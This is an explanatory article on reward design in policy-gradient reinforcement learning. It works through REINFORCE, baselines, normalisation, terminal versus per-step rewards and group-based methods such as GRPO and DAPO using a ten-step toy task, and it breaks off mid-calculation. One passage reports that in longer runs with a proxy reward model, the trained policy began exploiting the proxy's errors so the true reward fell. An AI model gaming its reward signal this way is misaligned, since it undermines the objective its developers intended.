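# Reward design in reinforcement learning: how a reward's shape decides whether baselines and normalisation help

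## The policy-gradient rule and the features of a reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Policy-gradient methods, one family of reinforcement-learning algorithms, make an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. Practitioners usually subtract a reference level from the reward (a baseline), and many also divide by a measure of how widely rewards vary (normalisation). Textbooks tend to present the subtraction as a way to reduce noise. How much either step helps, and sometimes whether it helps at all, depends on when the reward arrives, how often it differs from one attempt to the next, and where its zero point is.

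### Policies, episodes and returns

At each step the agent observes a state $s$, picks an action $a$, receives a reward $r$ (a single number) and moves to a new state. The policy is the agent's rule for picking actions. In policy-gradient methods it is a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$, usually the weights of a neural network. For a finite list of actions, the network outputs one number per action, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. For a continuous action, such as the torque on a motor, the network outputs the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve, and the agent draws its action from that curve (Lehmann, 2024, *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). In a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or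 piece of a word), and the policy is the model itself.

An episode is one complete attempt at the task, from start to end: a game of chess, a run through a maze, an answer to a question. The return from step $t$ is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) with $\gamma = 0.99$, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that takes 17, so the agent has a mild incentive to finish sooner. When the episode length is fixed and known, $\gamma$ can be 1.

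### From expected reward to an update

Write $\tau$ for a whole episode, $p_\theta(\tau)$ for its probability under the current policy and $R(\tau)$ for its return. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, start from the objective that policy-gradient methods for language models share, the expected return:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau)$$

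Training moves $\theta$ uphill on $J$ in small steps, $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta J$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The return of a given episode does not change when $\theta$ changes. Only its probability does, so the gradient is $\sum_\tau R(\tau) \nabla_\theta p_\theta(\tau)$. That sum runs over every possible episode, which is hopeless to compute, and it is not an average over episodes that the agent would actually produce, so the agent cannot estimate it by sampling either. A piece of school calculus gets round the problem. The derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla p = p\, \nabla \log p$, and therefore

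$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

Now it is an average, and a batch of sampled episodes can estimate it.

One step remains. The probability of an episode is a product of the probability of the starting state, the policy's probability for each action, and the environment's probability for each next state. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and every term that belongs to the environment drops out of the gradient because it does not contain $\theta$. What is left is

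$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The quantity $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the score of the action. It points in the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely in that state. The gradient estimate is the return times the score, summed over the episode and averaged over episodes. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that this does not require differentiating through the simulator. The reward need not be differentiable either, because the method uses only its numerical value. It can therefore come from a chess result, a failed software test or a rater's thumbs-up.

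The formula still has a wasteful feature. It multiplies each action's score by the whole return, including rewards that the agent had already received before it acted. Those can go. Shen and colleagues show why: once the history up to step $t$ is fixed, the earlier rewards are a constant, and the score averages to zero over the policy's own choices because the action probabilities always sum to one. *On the "Causality" Step in Policy Gradient Derivations* (2026) reaches the same formula by a neater path. It treats each reward separately and pairs it only with the stretch of the episode that led up to it, so the unwanted terms never arise. Either way, with $\gamma = 1$, each action's score ends up multiplied by the return from that step on, and the update after an episode is

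$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_t G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Williams (1992) introduced this rule, called REINFORCE, in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. The name stands for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". In current terms, the nonnegative factor is the learning rate, the offset reinforcement is the reward minus a baseline, and the characteristic eligibility is the score.

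Williams also worked out the smallest case, with two actions and one logit $\theta$, where the agent takes action 1 with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Let $y$ be 1 if the agent takes action 1 and 0 if it takes the other. The score is then $y - p$. Start at $p = 1/2$ with a learning rate of 0.1. If the agent takes action 1 and the return is 1, the logit rises by $0.1 \times 1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$ and $p$ goes from 0.500 to about 0.512. If the return is 0, the logit doesn't change. If it is −1, $p$ falls to about 0.488. At $p = 0.99$, action 1 has a score of only 0.01 and the other action has a score of −0.99, so for the same return an unlikely action changes the policy far more than a likely one.

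*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) notes that when the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the update resembles supervised learning, which trains a model to imitate given examples. Here the model generates the examples itself, and those that failed contribute nothing to the update.

Williams proved that the average REINFORCE update never points in a direction that lowers expected reward, and that with a single learning rate for all parameters it points exactly along the gradient. Individual updates, however, come from a handful of random episodes and can point in any direction. Williams observes that in the two-action case with rewards of 0 and 1, the expected movement is always towards the better action, but the learner can still settle permanently on the worse one. He compares this to a random walk between two absorbing barriers, where a drift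 to the right makes the walk more likely to end at the right-hand barrier but doesn't rule out the left. The scatter of the updates therefore matters even when the gradient estimate is unbiased.

### Baselines, advantages and critics

A baseline is a number the algorithm subtracts from the return before the update, and it does not depend on the action taken. Subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged, for the same reason that the algorithm could drop past rewards, but it changes the individual updates.

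The advantage of an action is how much better it does than the policy's average in the same state. It is defined as $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking $a$ in state $s$ and $V(s)$ is the expected return from $s$ when the policy chooses the action. The advantages in any state average to zero when weighted by the policy's action probabilities.

Normalisation means dividing rewards, returns or advantages by a measure of their spread, most often the standard deviation, and usually after subtracting their mean.

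A critic is a learned estimate of the expected return, usually a neural network trained alongside the policy. It can serve as a baseline, or it can replace the part of the return that the agent has not yet observed. The second use typically makes the updates steadier, but any errors in the critic's estimates carry over into them.

Two algorithms recur in the literature on language models. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) takes several gradient steps on each batch of episodes, usually with advantages estimated by a critic, and clips the update once an action's probability has moved too far from its old value. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps the clipping but drops the critic. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

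### What makes up the shape of a reward

Two rewards can favour the same behaviour and still lead to very different training. The differences come from a few features of the rewards, which are easy to confuse with one another.

Timing is the most visible feature of a reward. A terminal reward arrives once, at the end of the episode, for an outcome such as winning the game or getting the final answer right. Per-step rewards arrive after individual actions. Researchers who train language models call these outcome rewards and process rewards. Designers sometimes add per-step rewards to guide the agent towards the behaviour that the original reward favours, a practice called shaping. Under a purely terminal reward without discounting, every action in the episode gets the same return, whether it was good or bad. Williams found the episodic version of REINFORCE especially slow, and attributed this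 to its spreading credit or blame evenly over all past steps.

A reward's rarity is separate from its timing, though the usual word "sparse" covers both. Murphy describes a sparse reward as one that is zero for almost all states and actions. Such a reward may be rare, meaning that few of the behaviours the policy now tries will earn it, or delayed, meaning that it comes many steps after the actions that earned it. A win at chess against an equal opponent is delayed but quite common, while a jackpot on a slot machine is immediate but very rare. Rarity also depends on the policy. The same mathematics problem yields a rare reward for a weak model and a near-certain one for a strong model, so a reward can stop being rare during training.

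Rewards also differ in how many values they can take. A binary reward has two, while a graded reward has many and so can separate a near miss from a hopeless attempt. In Murphy's example, an agent has a goal to reach, and the designer can give a reward of 1 if the state matches the goal and 0 otherwise, or a reward based on how similar the state is to the goal. Language-model training uses both kinds. A program that compares an answer with the key gives a binary reward, and a reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences, gives a score on a continuous scale.

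The offset is where zero lies relative to the rewards. A designer can score success and failure as 1 and 0, as 0 and −1, or as 101 and 100, with the same gap between them each time. In bare REINFORCE, a return of zero produces no update, so the offset determines which episodes change the policy. Williams notes that with rewards of 1 and 0, no baseline and a suitable learning rate, the two-action rule coincides with an older scheme called linear reward-inaction, in which success strengthens the action and failure does nothing. If the same outcomes are scored as 0 and −1, only failure changes the policy, by weakening the action.

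Scale is the size of the gaps between outcomes. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the bare REINFORCE update by ten, which has the same effect as a learning rate ten times larger.

The length of the episode also matters, because adding a constant to every step's reward can change which behaviour is best unless all episodes have the same length. When a cart has to keep a pole upright, a reward of 1 for each step until the pole falls makes longer episodes earn more, as they should. With the same reward, a robot in a maze would do best never to leave, whereas a reward of −1 per step would encourage it to find the exit quickly.

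### The ten-step task

A very small task is enough to show most of these effects, and every quantity in it can be worked out by hand. An episode lasts exactly ten steps. At each step the agent picks one of two actions, one of which is right, and it does not know in advance which. The policy has a separate logit $\theta_t$ for each step, so the probability of the right action at step $t$ is

$$p_t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta_t}}$$

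All ten logits start at zero, so every $p_t$ starts at 1/2. There is no discounting. A wrong action does not end the episode or change the later steps.

From the two-action case above, the score for $\theta_t$ is $1 - p_t$ when the agent picks the right action at step $t$ and $-p_t$ when it picks the wrong one, so at the start it is $+1/2$ or $-1/2$. The ten logits are independent, so updating one doesn't change the probabilities at the other nine steps. In this respect the task is simpler than training a neural network, where the steps share parameters and an update from one step can help or harm another.

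Three rewards apply to this task. Reward A gives 1 at the end if all ten actions were right, and 0 otherwise. Reward B gives 0.1 immediately after each right action. Reward C is A minus 1, so it gives 0 at the end if all ten actions were right, and −1 otherwise.

| | Reward A | Reward B | Reward C |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it pays | once, after step ten | after each action | once, after step ten |
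| Total for ten right | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total for nine right | 0 | 0.9 | −1 |
| Total for none right | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The best policy under all three rewards is to pick the right action every time. C equals A minus 1 in every episode, so any difference between them in training comes from the offset. A and B are harder to compare because B gives reward earlier, its total is graded rather than binary, and an untrained policy gets some of it in almost every episode. A reward that added up 0.1 for each right action but gave the sum only after step ten would keep the grading and remove the early reward, so comparing it with B would help show how much of B's effect comes from timing alone.

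## Rewards given only at the end of an episode

A terminal reward is always delayed and often rare. Much of the difficulty that people attribute to the delay comes from the rarity. On the ten-step task, it is easy to vary either the delay or the rarity while holding the other fixed.

### Gradient sizes on the ten-step task

Under reward A, the expected return is the probability of getting all ten actions right, $J_A = p_1 p_2 \cdots p_{10}$. The derivative of $p_t$ with respect to its own logit is $p_t(1-p_t)$, so at the start, when every $p_t$ is 1/2, the expected gradient for each logit is

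$$\frac{\partial J_A}{\partial \theta_t} = (1-p_t)\, p_1 p_2 \cdots p_{10} = \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{1024} = \frac{1}{2048}$$

Under reward B, the expected return is $J_B = 0.1\,(p_1 + \cdots + p_{10})$, and the same calculation gives

$$\frac{\partial J_B}{\partial \theta_t} = 0.1\, p_t (1-p_t) = \frac{1}{40}$$

which is about 51 times larger. The figure of 1/2048 is also an average over very uneven experience. In 1,023 of every 1,024 episodes A pays nothing and bare REINFORCE changes nothing. In the remaining one, every logit rises by half the learning rate. An agent has about a 37% chance of going through its first 1,024 episodes without a single success.

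The delayed-sum reward adds up 0.1 for each right action but gives the total only after step ten. Its expected return equals B's for every policy, so its expected gradient is also 1/40, or 0.025. The delay doesn't change the average update, but it increases the variance. Under B, the update to the tenth logit (before multiplying by the learning rate) is 0.05 if the tenth action was right and 0 if it was wrong. Under the delayed sum, it ranges from −0.45 to +0.5, depending mostly on nine actions that the tenth logit doesn't affect. A baseline removes much of this extra variance.

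The opposite case is a reward that is rare but immediate. Suppose an episode lasts one step and the agent has 1,024 buttons to choose from, where one button gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. If all the logits start equal, the expected gradient for the rewarded button's logit is $\frac{1}{1024} \times \frac{1023}{1024}$, just under 1/1024, so the agent has almost nothing to learn from even though the reward is immediate.

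The factor of 51 doesn't last, because each success under A makes the next one more likely. With a learning rate of 0.1, a single success raises the chance of a perfect episode from 1 in 1,024 to about 1 in 800. If every update equalled its expected value, the success rate would take about 5,100 episodes to climb from 0.1% to 4%, and fewer than 700 more to reach 50%. Once the success rate passes about 8%, A's expected gradient is larger than B's. The learning curve is therefore flat for a long time and then steep. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) describes the same pattern in language models, where every sampled answer to a hard prompt is wrong for many consecutive training steps before the model abruptly starts solving it.

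If a language model has a 50% chance of making each of ten tool calls correctly, it completes the whole task about once in a thousand attempts. *E3-TIR* (2026) uses this calculation to explain why agents that learn only from their own exploration get so little positive feedback early on.

### How much delay costs

A terminal reward gives every action the same return, so a language model's gradient estimate is the same whether one treats a whole answer as a single action or each token as a separate action, as Jang (2026) points out in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*. For an answer of $T$ tokens, the variance of the estimate contains $T$ variance terms and $T(T-1)/2$ covariance terms. In the worst case, where the terms all vary together, the variance grows with the square of the answer's length. This is a real problem for long answers, but a mild one compared with a probability that halves with every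 step.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, quantify the difficulty of each problem separately. They study offline learning, where an algorithm must find a good policy from a fixed set of recorded episodes. Let $H$ be the number of steps and $\varepsilon$ the acceptable shortfall from the best policy. If each episode carries one label whose expected value is the sum of its per-step rewards, the number of episodes needed grows in the worst case as $H^4/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. For data that record the reward at every step, the comparable lower bound from earlier work is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. Collapsing $H$ labels into one therefore adds a factor of $H$. Their worst case closely resembles the ten-step task, since it is a fixed chain with one state and two possible actions at each step.

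They then change the label so that it is 1 only if every step succeeded, as under reward A. Any algorithm may then need on the order of $2^H$ episodes, even if the recorded policy takes every right action at least half as often as the best policy does. That is about a thousand episodes for ten steps and about $10^{15}$ for fifty. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) had already argued that labels for whole episodes are not inherently harder to learn from than labels for each step, provided the data cover the relevant behaviour well. This holds for summed rewards, up to the factor of $H$, but fails badly for a reward that requires every step to succeed.

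### Learning to reach a moving target

Offline results concern how much information a dataset holds, but an agent that learns by REINFORCE also has to collect its own data. Vastola and Rajan (2026) solve a small model of this mathematically in *Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*. They call rare rewards spatially sparse and delayed rewards temporally sparse.

Their agent moves through a space of $D$ dimensions for $M$ steps, choosing a velocity at each step, and tries to finish at a target, which may be moving. Its return is large only if it ends within about $1/\sqrt{\kappa}$ of the target, so a higher $\kappa$ means a smaller target. A penalty for effort also discourages fast movement.

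How fast the agent learns depends on a quantity that Vastola and Rajan call the hitting probability. If exploration noise is equal in all directions and the agent's average endpoint lies at distance $d$ from the target, it is

$$p_{\text{hit}} = \left(\frac{\tilde\beta}{2\pi}\right)^{D/2} e^{-\tilde\beta d^2/2}, \qquad \frac{1}{\tilde\beta} = \frac{1}{\kappa} + \sigma^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance that exploration adds to the endpoint in each direction. The effective width of the target is $1/\sqrt{\tilde\beta}$. More exploration makes the target wider in effect, because a noisy agent sometimes hits it by accident.

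Within about one effective width of the target, the agent closes the remaining distance quickly. From further away, the learning time grows roughly as

$$t_* \propto \frac{e^{\tilde\beta d_0^2/2}}{d_0^2}$$

where $d_0$ is the initial distance. By this formula, an agent that starts five widths away needs more than fifty times as long as one that starts four widths away. Learning time also grows exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions. It does not grow with the number of time steps, and the authors' simulations in one and two dimensions, with 500 random seeds, agree.

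Adding steps doesn't make a hit rarer in the pursuit task, because only the sum of the movements determines whether the agent hits the target, and Vastola and Rajan scale the starting policy so that the spread of initial endpoints stays the same. In the ten-step task under reward A, every step has to go right, so each extra step acts like an extra spatial dimension. Going from ten steps to twenty reduces the chance of success from one in 1,024 to about one in a million.

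Delaying the reward does affect learning in the pursuit task. When the agent first learns to reach the target, its path is crooked because the target reward depends only on where it ends up. It straightens the path later, in response to the weaker effort penalty. This refinement takes extra time, but the remaining error still shrinks exponentially however many steps there are.

The exponential slowdown is also avoidable. If the agent explores widely while it is far from the target and less as it gets close, learning time grows with only the cube of the initial distance, though still exponentially with the number of dimensions. A similar effect, which Vastola and Rajan call an implicit curriculum, can happen without a deliberate schedule. In a richer version of the task, the agent observes features of the target, such as its velocity, and learns weights that turn them into movements. When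 these features vary a lot between episodes, REINFORCE at first moves the weights away from their correct values. The agent's endpoints then spread out along the direction of its error, hits become more common, and learning takes polynomial rather than exponential time.

The model is very simple. The policy is linear, each time step has its own parameters, and the agent's actions do not affect the target or anything it observes later. The equations also describe only the average update, without noise. This omission matters most for the comparison with delay, because a delayed reward harms learning mainly by adding noise. The model gives good reason to think that rare rewards can slow learning exponentially. Its evidence that delay does little harm applies only to the average update, which giving the summed reward at the end also left unchanged in the ten-step task.

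### Reward variance and the flat objective

Rarity is one way for a reward to give a policy little to learn from. A graded reward model can have the same effect if it gives nearly equal scores to all the outputs that the policy is likely to produce. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, cover both cases with a single quantity, reward variance. For a prompt $x$ and outputs $y, y'$ that the policy draws independently, it is

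$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{y, y'}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

or half the average squared difference between two outputs' rewards. This is a property of the reward and the policy together, and is separate from the noise in the gradient estimate. At the start of the ten-step task it is about 0.001 for reward A and 0.025 for the total under B. The delayed sum also has 0.025, since the time of payment doesn't enter into the definition.

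Razin and colleagues prove that low reward variance makes the objective flat around the current policy. Specifically, the time that training needs to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_{\theta(0)}(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where the average runs over the training prompts and $\pi_{\theta(0)}$ is the initial policy. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum is ten times longer, and the actual time may be longer still. It was already known that for softmax policies the gradient shrinks as the reward variance does. That alone would not prove slow learning, because a small gradient might grow quickly. The new step in the proof is that the higher derivatives shrink as well, so the policy can't move quickly out of the flat region. The bound applies to any reward one cares to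 measure, including the true reward when training uses a proxy.

A reward model can therefore be perfectly accurate and still make training slow. Accuracy here means the share of output pairs that the reward model ranks in the right order, regardless of the gaps between their scores. Razin and colleagues compare two extreme cases. One reward model ranks every pair correctly but gives almost the same score to all the likely outputs, and training with it can take arbitrarily long. The other gets nearly every ranking wrong but scores one good output much higher than everything else, and training with it raises the true reward in a time at most proportional to one over that output's initial probability. Even the fast case therefore depends on the policy already producing a good output occasionally. They also prove that the best reward model can depend on the starting policy.

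The authors assume exact gradients and very small steps for these proofs, and for the comparison of reward models they also assume a policy with a separate logit for every possible output. They dropped these assumptions in their experiments, where they fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with RLOO. This policy-gradient method subtracts the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt from each answer's reward, and does not divide by the spread. ArmoRM, a strong existing reward model, served as the true reward. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of data and built a sixth by compressing the gaps in the true reward while keeping its ranking. They then put all the rewards on a common scale.

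The five trained proxies ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs correctly on the policy's own outputs, and their reward variances ranged from 0.314 to 0.630. The compressed reward model was perfectly accurate but had a variance of 0.111, and it raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate proxies did. The true reward had a variance of 0.256, and for the first couple of epochs, training on it directly raised it more slowly than training on a proxy did. After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.982 with the gain in the reward used for training and at 0.834 with the gain in true reward. Accuracy on the policy's own outputs correlated at −0.283 with the gain in true reward.

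The exact correlations don't mean much, because there were so few reward functions and one was built to be accurate but uninformative. In particular, the negative correlation doesn't show that accuracy is harmful. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain in true reward better than either alone, with a correlation of 0.940. In longer runs with a proxy, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, as the policy began to exploit the proxy's errors. In a second set of experiments, one public reward model had the highest variance for every language model tested. It produced the largest gains in its own score, but those gains didn't carry over to the true reward because its accuracy was low.

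### Unanimous groups

Methods such as GRPO estimate advantages from a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, so for them low reward variance takes a very concrete form. If all $G$ answers receive the same reward, each one equals the group's mean, every advantage is zero, and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. With right-or-wrong marking and independent answers that are each correct with probability $p$, all $G$ are right with probability $p^G$ and all are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$. These two outcomes exclude each other, so

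$$P(\text{unanimous group}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied this formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, each with Llama-3.1-8B's success rate over 64 attempts. They calculated that 44% of groups would be unanimous at the common group size of 8. To check the formula, they drew groups directly from the recorded attempts and got 43%. The table compares their figures with those for three fixed success rates, the lowest being reward A's at the start of the ten-step task.

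| Share of groups that are unanimous | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate 1/2 | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Success rate 1/20 | 81% | 66% | 44% | 19% | 4% |
| Success rate 1/1,024 | 99.6% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 96.9% | 93.9% |
| Big-Math problems (Bay and Yearick) | 59% | 44% | 32% | 23% | 17% |

Larger groups help most when the success rate is moderately low, and do little when success is very rare. Bay and Yearick also report that 11.2% of the problems would give unanimous groups at any size, because the model got them right either every time or never. That figure depends on stopping at 64 attempts, since a problem with no successes in 64 might have one in the next thousand. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) makes the same point about groups of 8. A model that solves a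 problem 5% of the time is almost certain to solve it at least once in 256 attempts, but eight attempts will all fail about two times in three.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an extreme case, a run on a task so far beyond the model's ability that every answer in every group was wrong. The reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for all 156 steps, so the model had no gradient to learn from.

When successes are rare, a group that does contain one has mostly negative advantages. One right answer among eight, for example, leaves seven with negative advantages. *HPO* (Sana, Piovesan and colleagues, 2026) gives these negative advantages less weight. On a task of diagnosing faults in mobile networks, its adaptive version reached a reward of 0.84, against 0.73 for GRPO. The wrong answers were still useful, since ignoring them altogether gave a reward of only 0.71 and shrank the model's answers to an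 average of 16 tokens.

The best-known way to handle unanimous groups, in which the answers are all right or all wrong, is to discard them. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduced a training method of the same name that does this in a step called dynamic sampling. The system keeps drawing prompts and answers until it has a full batch of mixed groups, then updates the model. Without this step, fewer prompts in each batch are useful as the model masters more of the training set, and the gradient gets smaller and noisier. DAPO scores answers +1 and −1 rather than 1 and 0, but subtracting the group's mean still reduces every score in an all-wrong group to zero.

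The DAPO team added their changes to GRPO one at a time while training Qwen2.5-32B. On the school mathematics competition AIME 2024, plain GRPO reached 30% accuracy, four other changes raised this to 42%, and dynamic sampling raised it to 50%, the largest single gain. Because dynamic sampling was added last, the result doesn't show how much it would have added on its own. The extra sampling had little effect on total training time, because generation time depends mostly on the slowest answers and the model needed fewer updates. In a simulation with 6,000 very simple artificial prompts, Bay and Yearick also found that learning was fastest with DAPO's rule, though it needed 3.5 times as many samples.

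*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling with groups of 8 didn't improve accuracy. Its explanation, that filtering can remove a prompt's correct answers and leave the wrong ones, can't be right because DAPO's rule discards whole groups. The result may still be a sign that the benefit varies between set-ups. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out a more basic limitation. Filtering stops prompts that provide no learning signal from diluting the update, but it doesn't extract any signal from them. The hardest prompts almost always produce all-wrong groups, so the system keeps discarding them and trains mostly on problems of medium difficulty.

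### Why terminal rewards have trained strong reasoning models

Terminal rewards have worked for training reasoning models. DAPO took a model from near 0% to 50% on AIME with rewards given only at the end of each answer, apart from a penalty for excessive length. Many other reasoning models have learned from a single right-or-wrong reward on answers thousands of tokens long. These models could not have learned this way if terminal rewards taught as little as reward A does at the start of the ten-step task.

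The explanation is that a pretrained model does not start with coin flips. It already solves many of its training problems some of the time, so the reward is delayed but not rare. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, make this precise for a simplified, linear kind of language model. Suppose that before reinforcement learning the model gives the right answer with probability $\alpha$. They prove that a variant of policy gradient can then reduce the error to $\varepsilon$ after roughly

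$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

checked answers, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $\gamma$ is not the discount factor but the margin by which correct tokens can be separated from incorrect ones. If the model starts by solving a problem one time in ten, $1/\alpha$ is only 10. A model that picked each of $N$ tokens at random from a vocabulary of $k$ would have $1/\alpha = k^N$, which is hopeless for an answer of any length. The same work contains a limit on what terminal rewards can do. Reducing the average error well below that of the pretrained model can take a number of checks that grows exponentially with the length of the answer. In the authors' simulations, examples with an initial success probability near zero stayed there under terminal rewards, whereas rewards for each token did improve them.

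In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to find a path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to the end of one of its branches. With ten branches of ten nodes each, the model never succeeded before training, and none of the four training methods they tried improved it. Two of these methods score individual steps by sampling continuations and counting how many succeed, but the continuations failed too, so these scores were also zero. With three branches of three nodes, the model succeeded about 20% of the time before training, and all four methods worked, including plain training on the final outcome. Both tasks had terminal rewards, but they differed in how often the untrained model succeeded.

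They also got the model to learn the ten-by-ten graphs from terminal rewards alone, without changing the algorithm, by making half of the training problems graphs with five branches of five nodes, which the model could sometimes solve. Some easier problems didn't help. Graphs with two long branches taught the model to check only two branches, and graphs with very short branches taught it a simple lookup, so neither skill carried over. This transfer depends on the problems sharing parameters, and the ten logits of the ten-step task share none.

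*MagicBeanStalk* (2026) measured how much a reward's rarity depends on the model. It tested gpt-oss-120b on 15,470 problems that another model, GPT-5-nano, did not always solve. Changing only the model moved 32.3% of the problems between the categories of never solved, sometimes solved and always solved. Raising gpt-oss-120b's limit on answer length from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens cut the share of hard problems from 33.1% to 10.6%.

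A training set with a good spread of difficulty can keep the reward from being rare as the model improves. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) gives a theoretical account in which the model learns tasks with few steps first, which makes success on somewhat longer tasks common enough to learn from. When the gap in length between one level of difficulty and the next is too large, the model gets almost no reward on the longer tasks for a long period before its accuracy on them jumps.

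## Subtracting a baseline

Rewards A and C differ only by a constant, but bare REINFORCE updates the policy only after a success with A and only after a failure with C. Subtracting a baseline removes this difference because the algorithm then measures returns relative to the baseline instead of zero.

### Why the average update stays the same

Let $b(s)$ be a baseline that may depend on the state but not on the action. Subtracting it from the return takes $b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ away from the update. Averaged over the policy's choice of action, this term is

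$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s) \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The first step uses $\pi \nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi$, and the second uses the fact that the action probabilities sum to 1. The average update stays the same even if the baseline is a wild guess, varies from state to state, or depends on earlier events in the episode. Subtracting a constant from every step's reward is a different operation, and it can change which behaviour is best when episodes vary in length.

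The proof requires $b$ to be the same whichever action the policy picks. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, give a sufficient condition for language models: a baseline may use extra information if, given the text so far, that information is independent of the next token. A reference solution meets this condition, but the rest of the model's own answer and that answer's reward don't.

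The proof also assumes that the actions come from the policy being updated. This is often only roughly true in large training systems, because one program generates the answers and another updates the model. The two can compute slightly different probabilities, and the generating program's copy of the model may be a few updates old. The standard correction multiplies each score by the ratio of the action's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the generating one. If the ratios are exact and computed over whole answers, the weighted score still averages to zero, but most systems cap or clip them to keep a few answers from dominating the update. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, point out that adding a constant to every reward then changes the expected update.

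They propose estimating the covariance between the reward and the weighted score instead, because adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the covariance. If the ratio applies to whole answers, subtracting the group's mean reward is enough to estimate this covariance without bias, up to a constant factor. If each token has its own clipped ratio, subtracting only the group mean generally leaves a bias, so the trainer also has to subtract the average weighted score.

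### Signal and noise on the ten-step task

A baseline can greatly change how much the updates vary. One measure of this is the number of episodes an agent must average before the standard deviation of its gradient estimate falls to the size of the expected gradient.

Take one logit at the start of the ten-step task, and let $\mu$ be its expected gradient. A single episode gives the estimate $g = (R - b)\,s$, where the score $s$ is $+1/2$ or $-1/2$. Averaging $N$ episodes divides the variance by $N$, so signal equals noise at $N = \mathrm{Var}(g)/\mu^2$. Since $s^2$ is 1/4 for both actions,

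$$\mathrm{Var}(g) = \tfrac{1}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)^2\big] - \mu^2 = \tfrac{1}{4}\Big[\mathrm{Var}(R) + (\mathbb{E}[R]-b)^2\Big] - \mu^2$$

and therefore

$$N = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R) + (\mathbb{E}[R] - b)^2}{4\mu^2} - 1$$

The baseline appears only in the term $(\mathbb{E}[R]-b)^2$, the squared distance between the baseline and the mean return. Using the mean return as the baseline makes this term zero and leaves everything else unchanged.

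Under reward A, $\mu = 1/2048$, so $4\mu^2 = 1/1024^2$. The variance of the return is $1023/1024^2$, which contributes 1,023 to the fraction. The mean return is 1/1024, so without a baseline the offset contributes only 1. The result is 1,023 episodes without a baseline and 1,022 with one. Reward C has the same $\mu$ and variance, but its mean return is $-1023/1024$, so its offset contributes $1023^2$, or 1,046,529.

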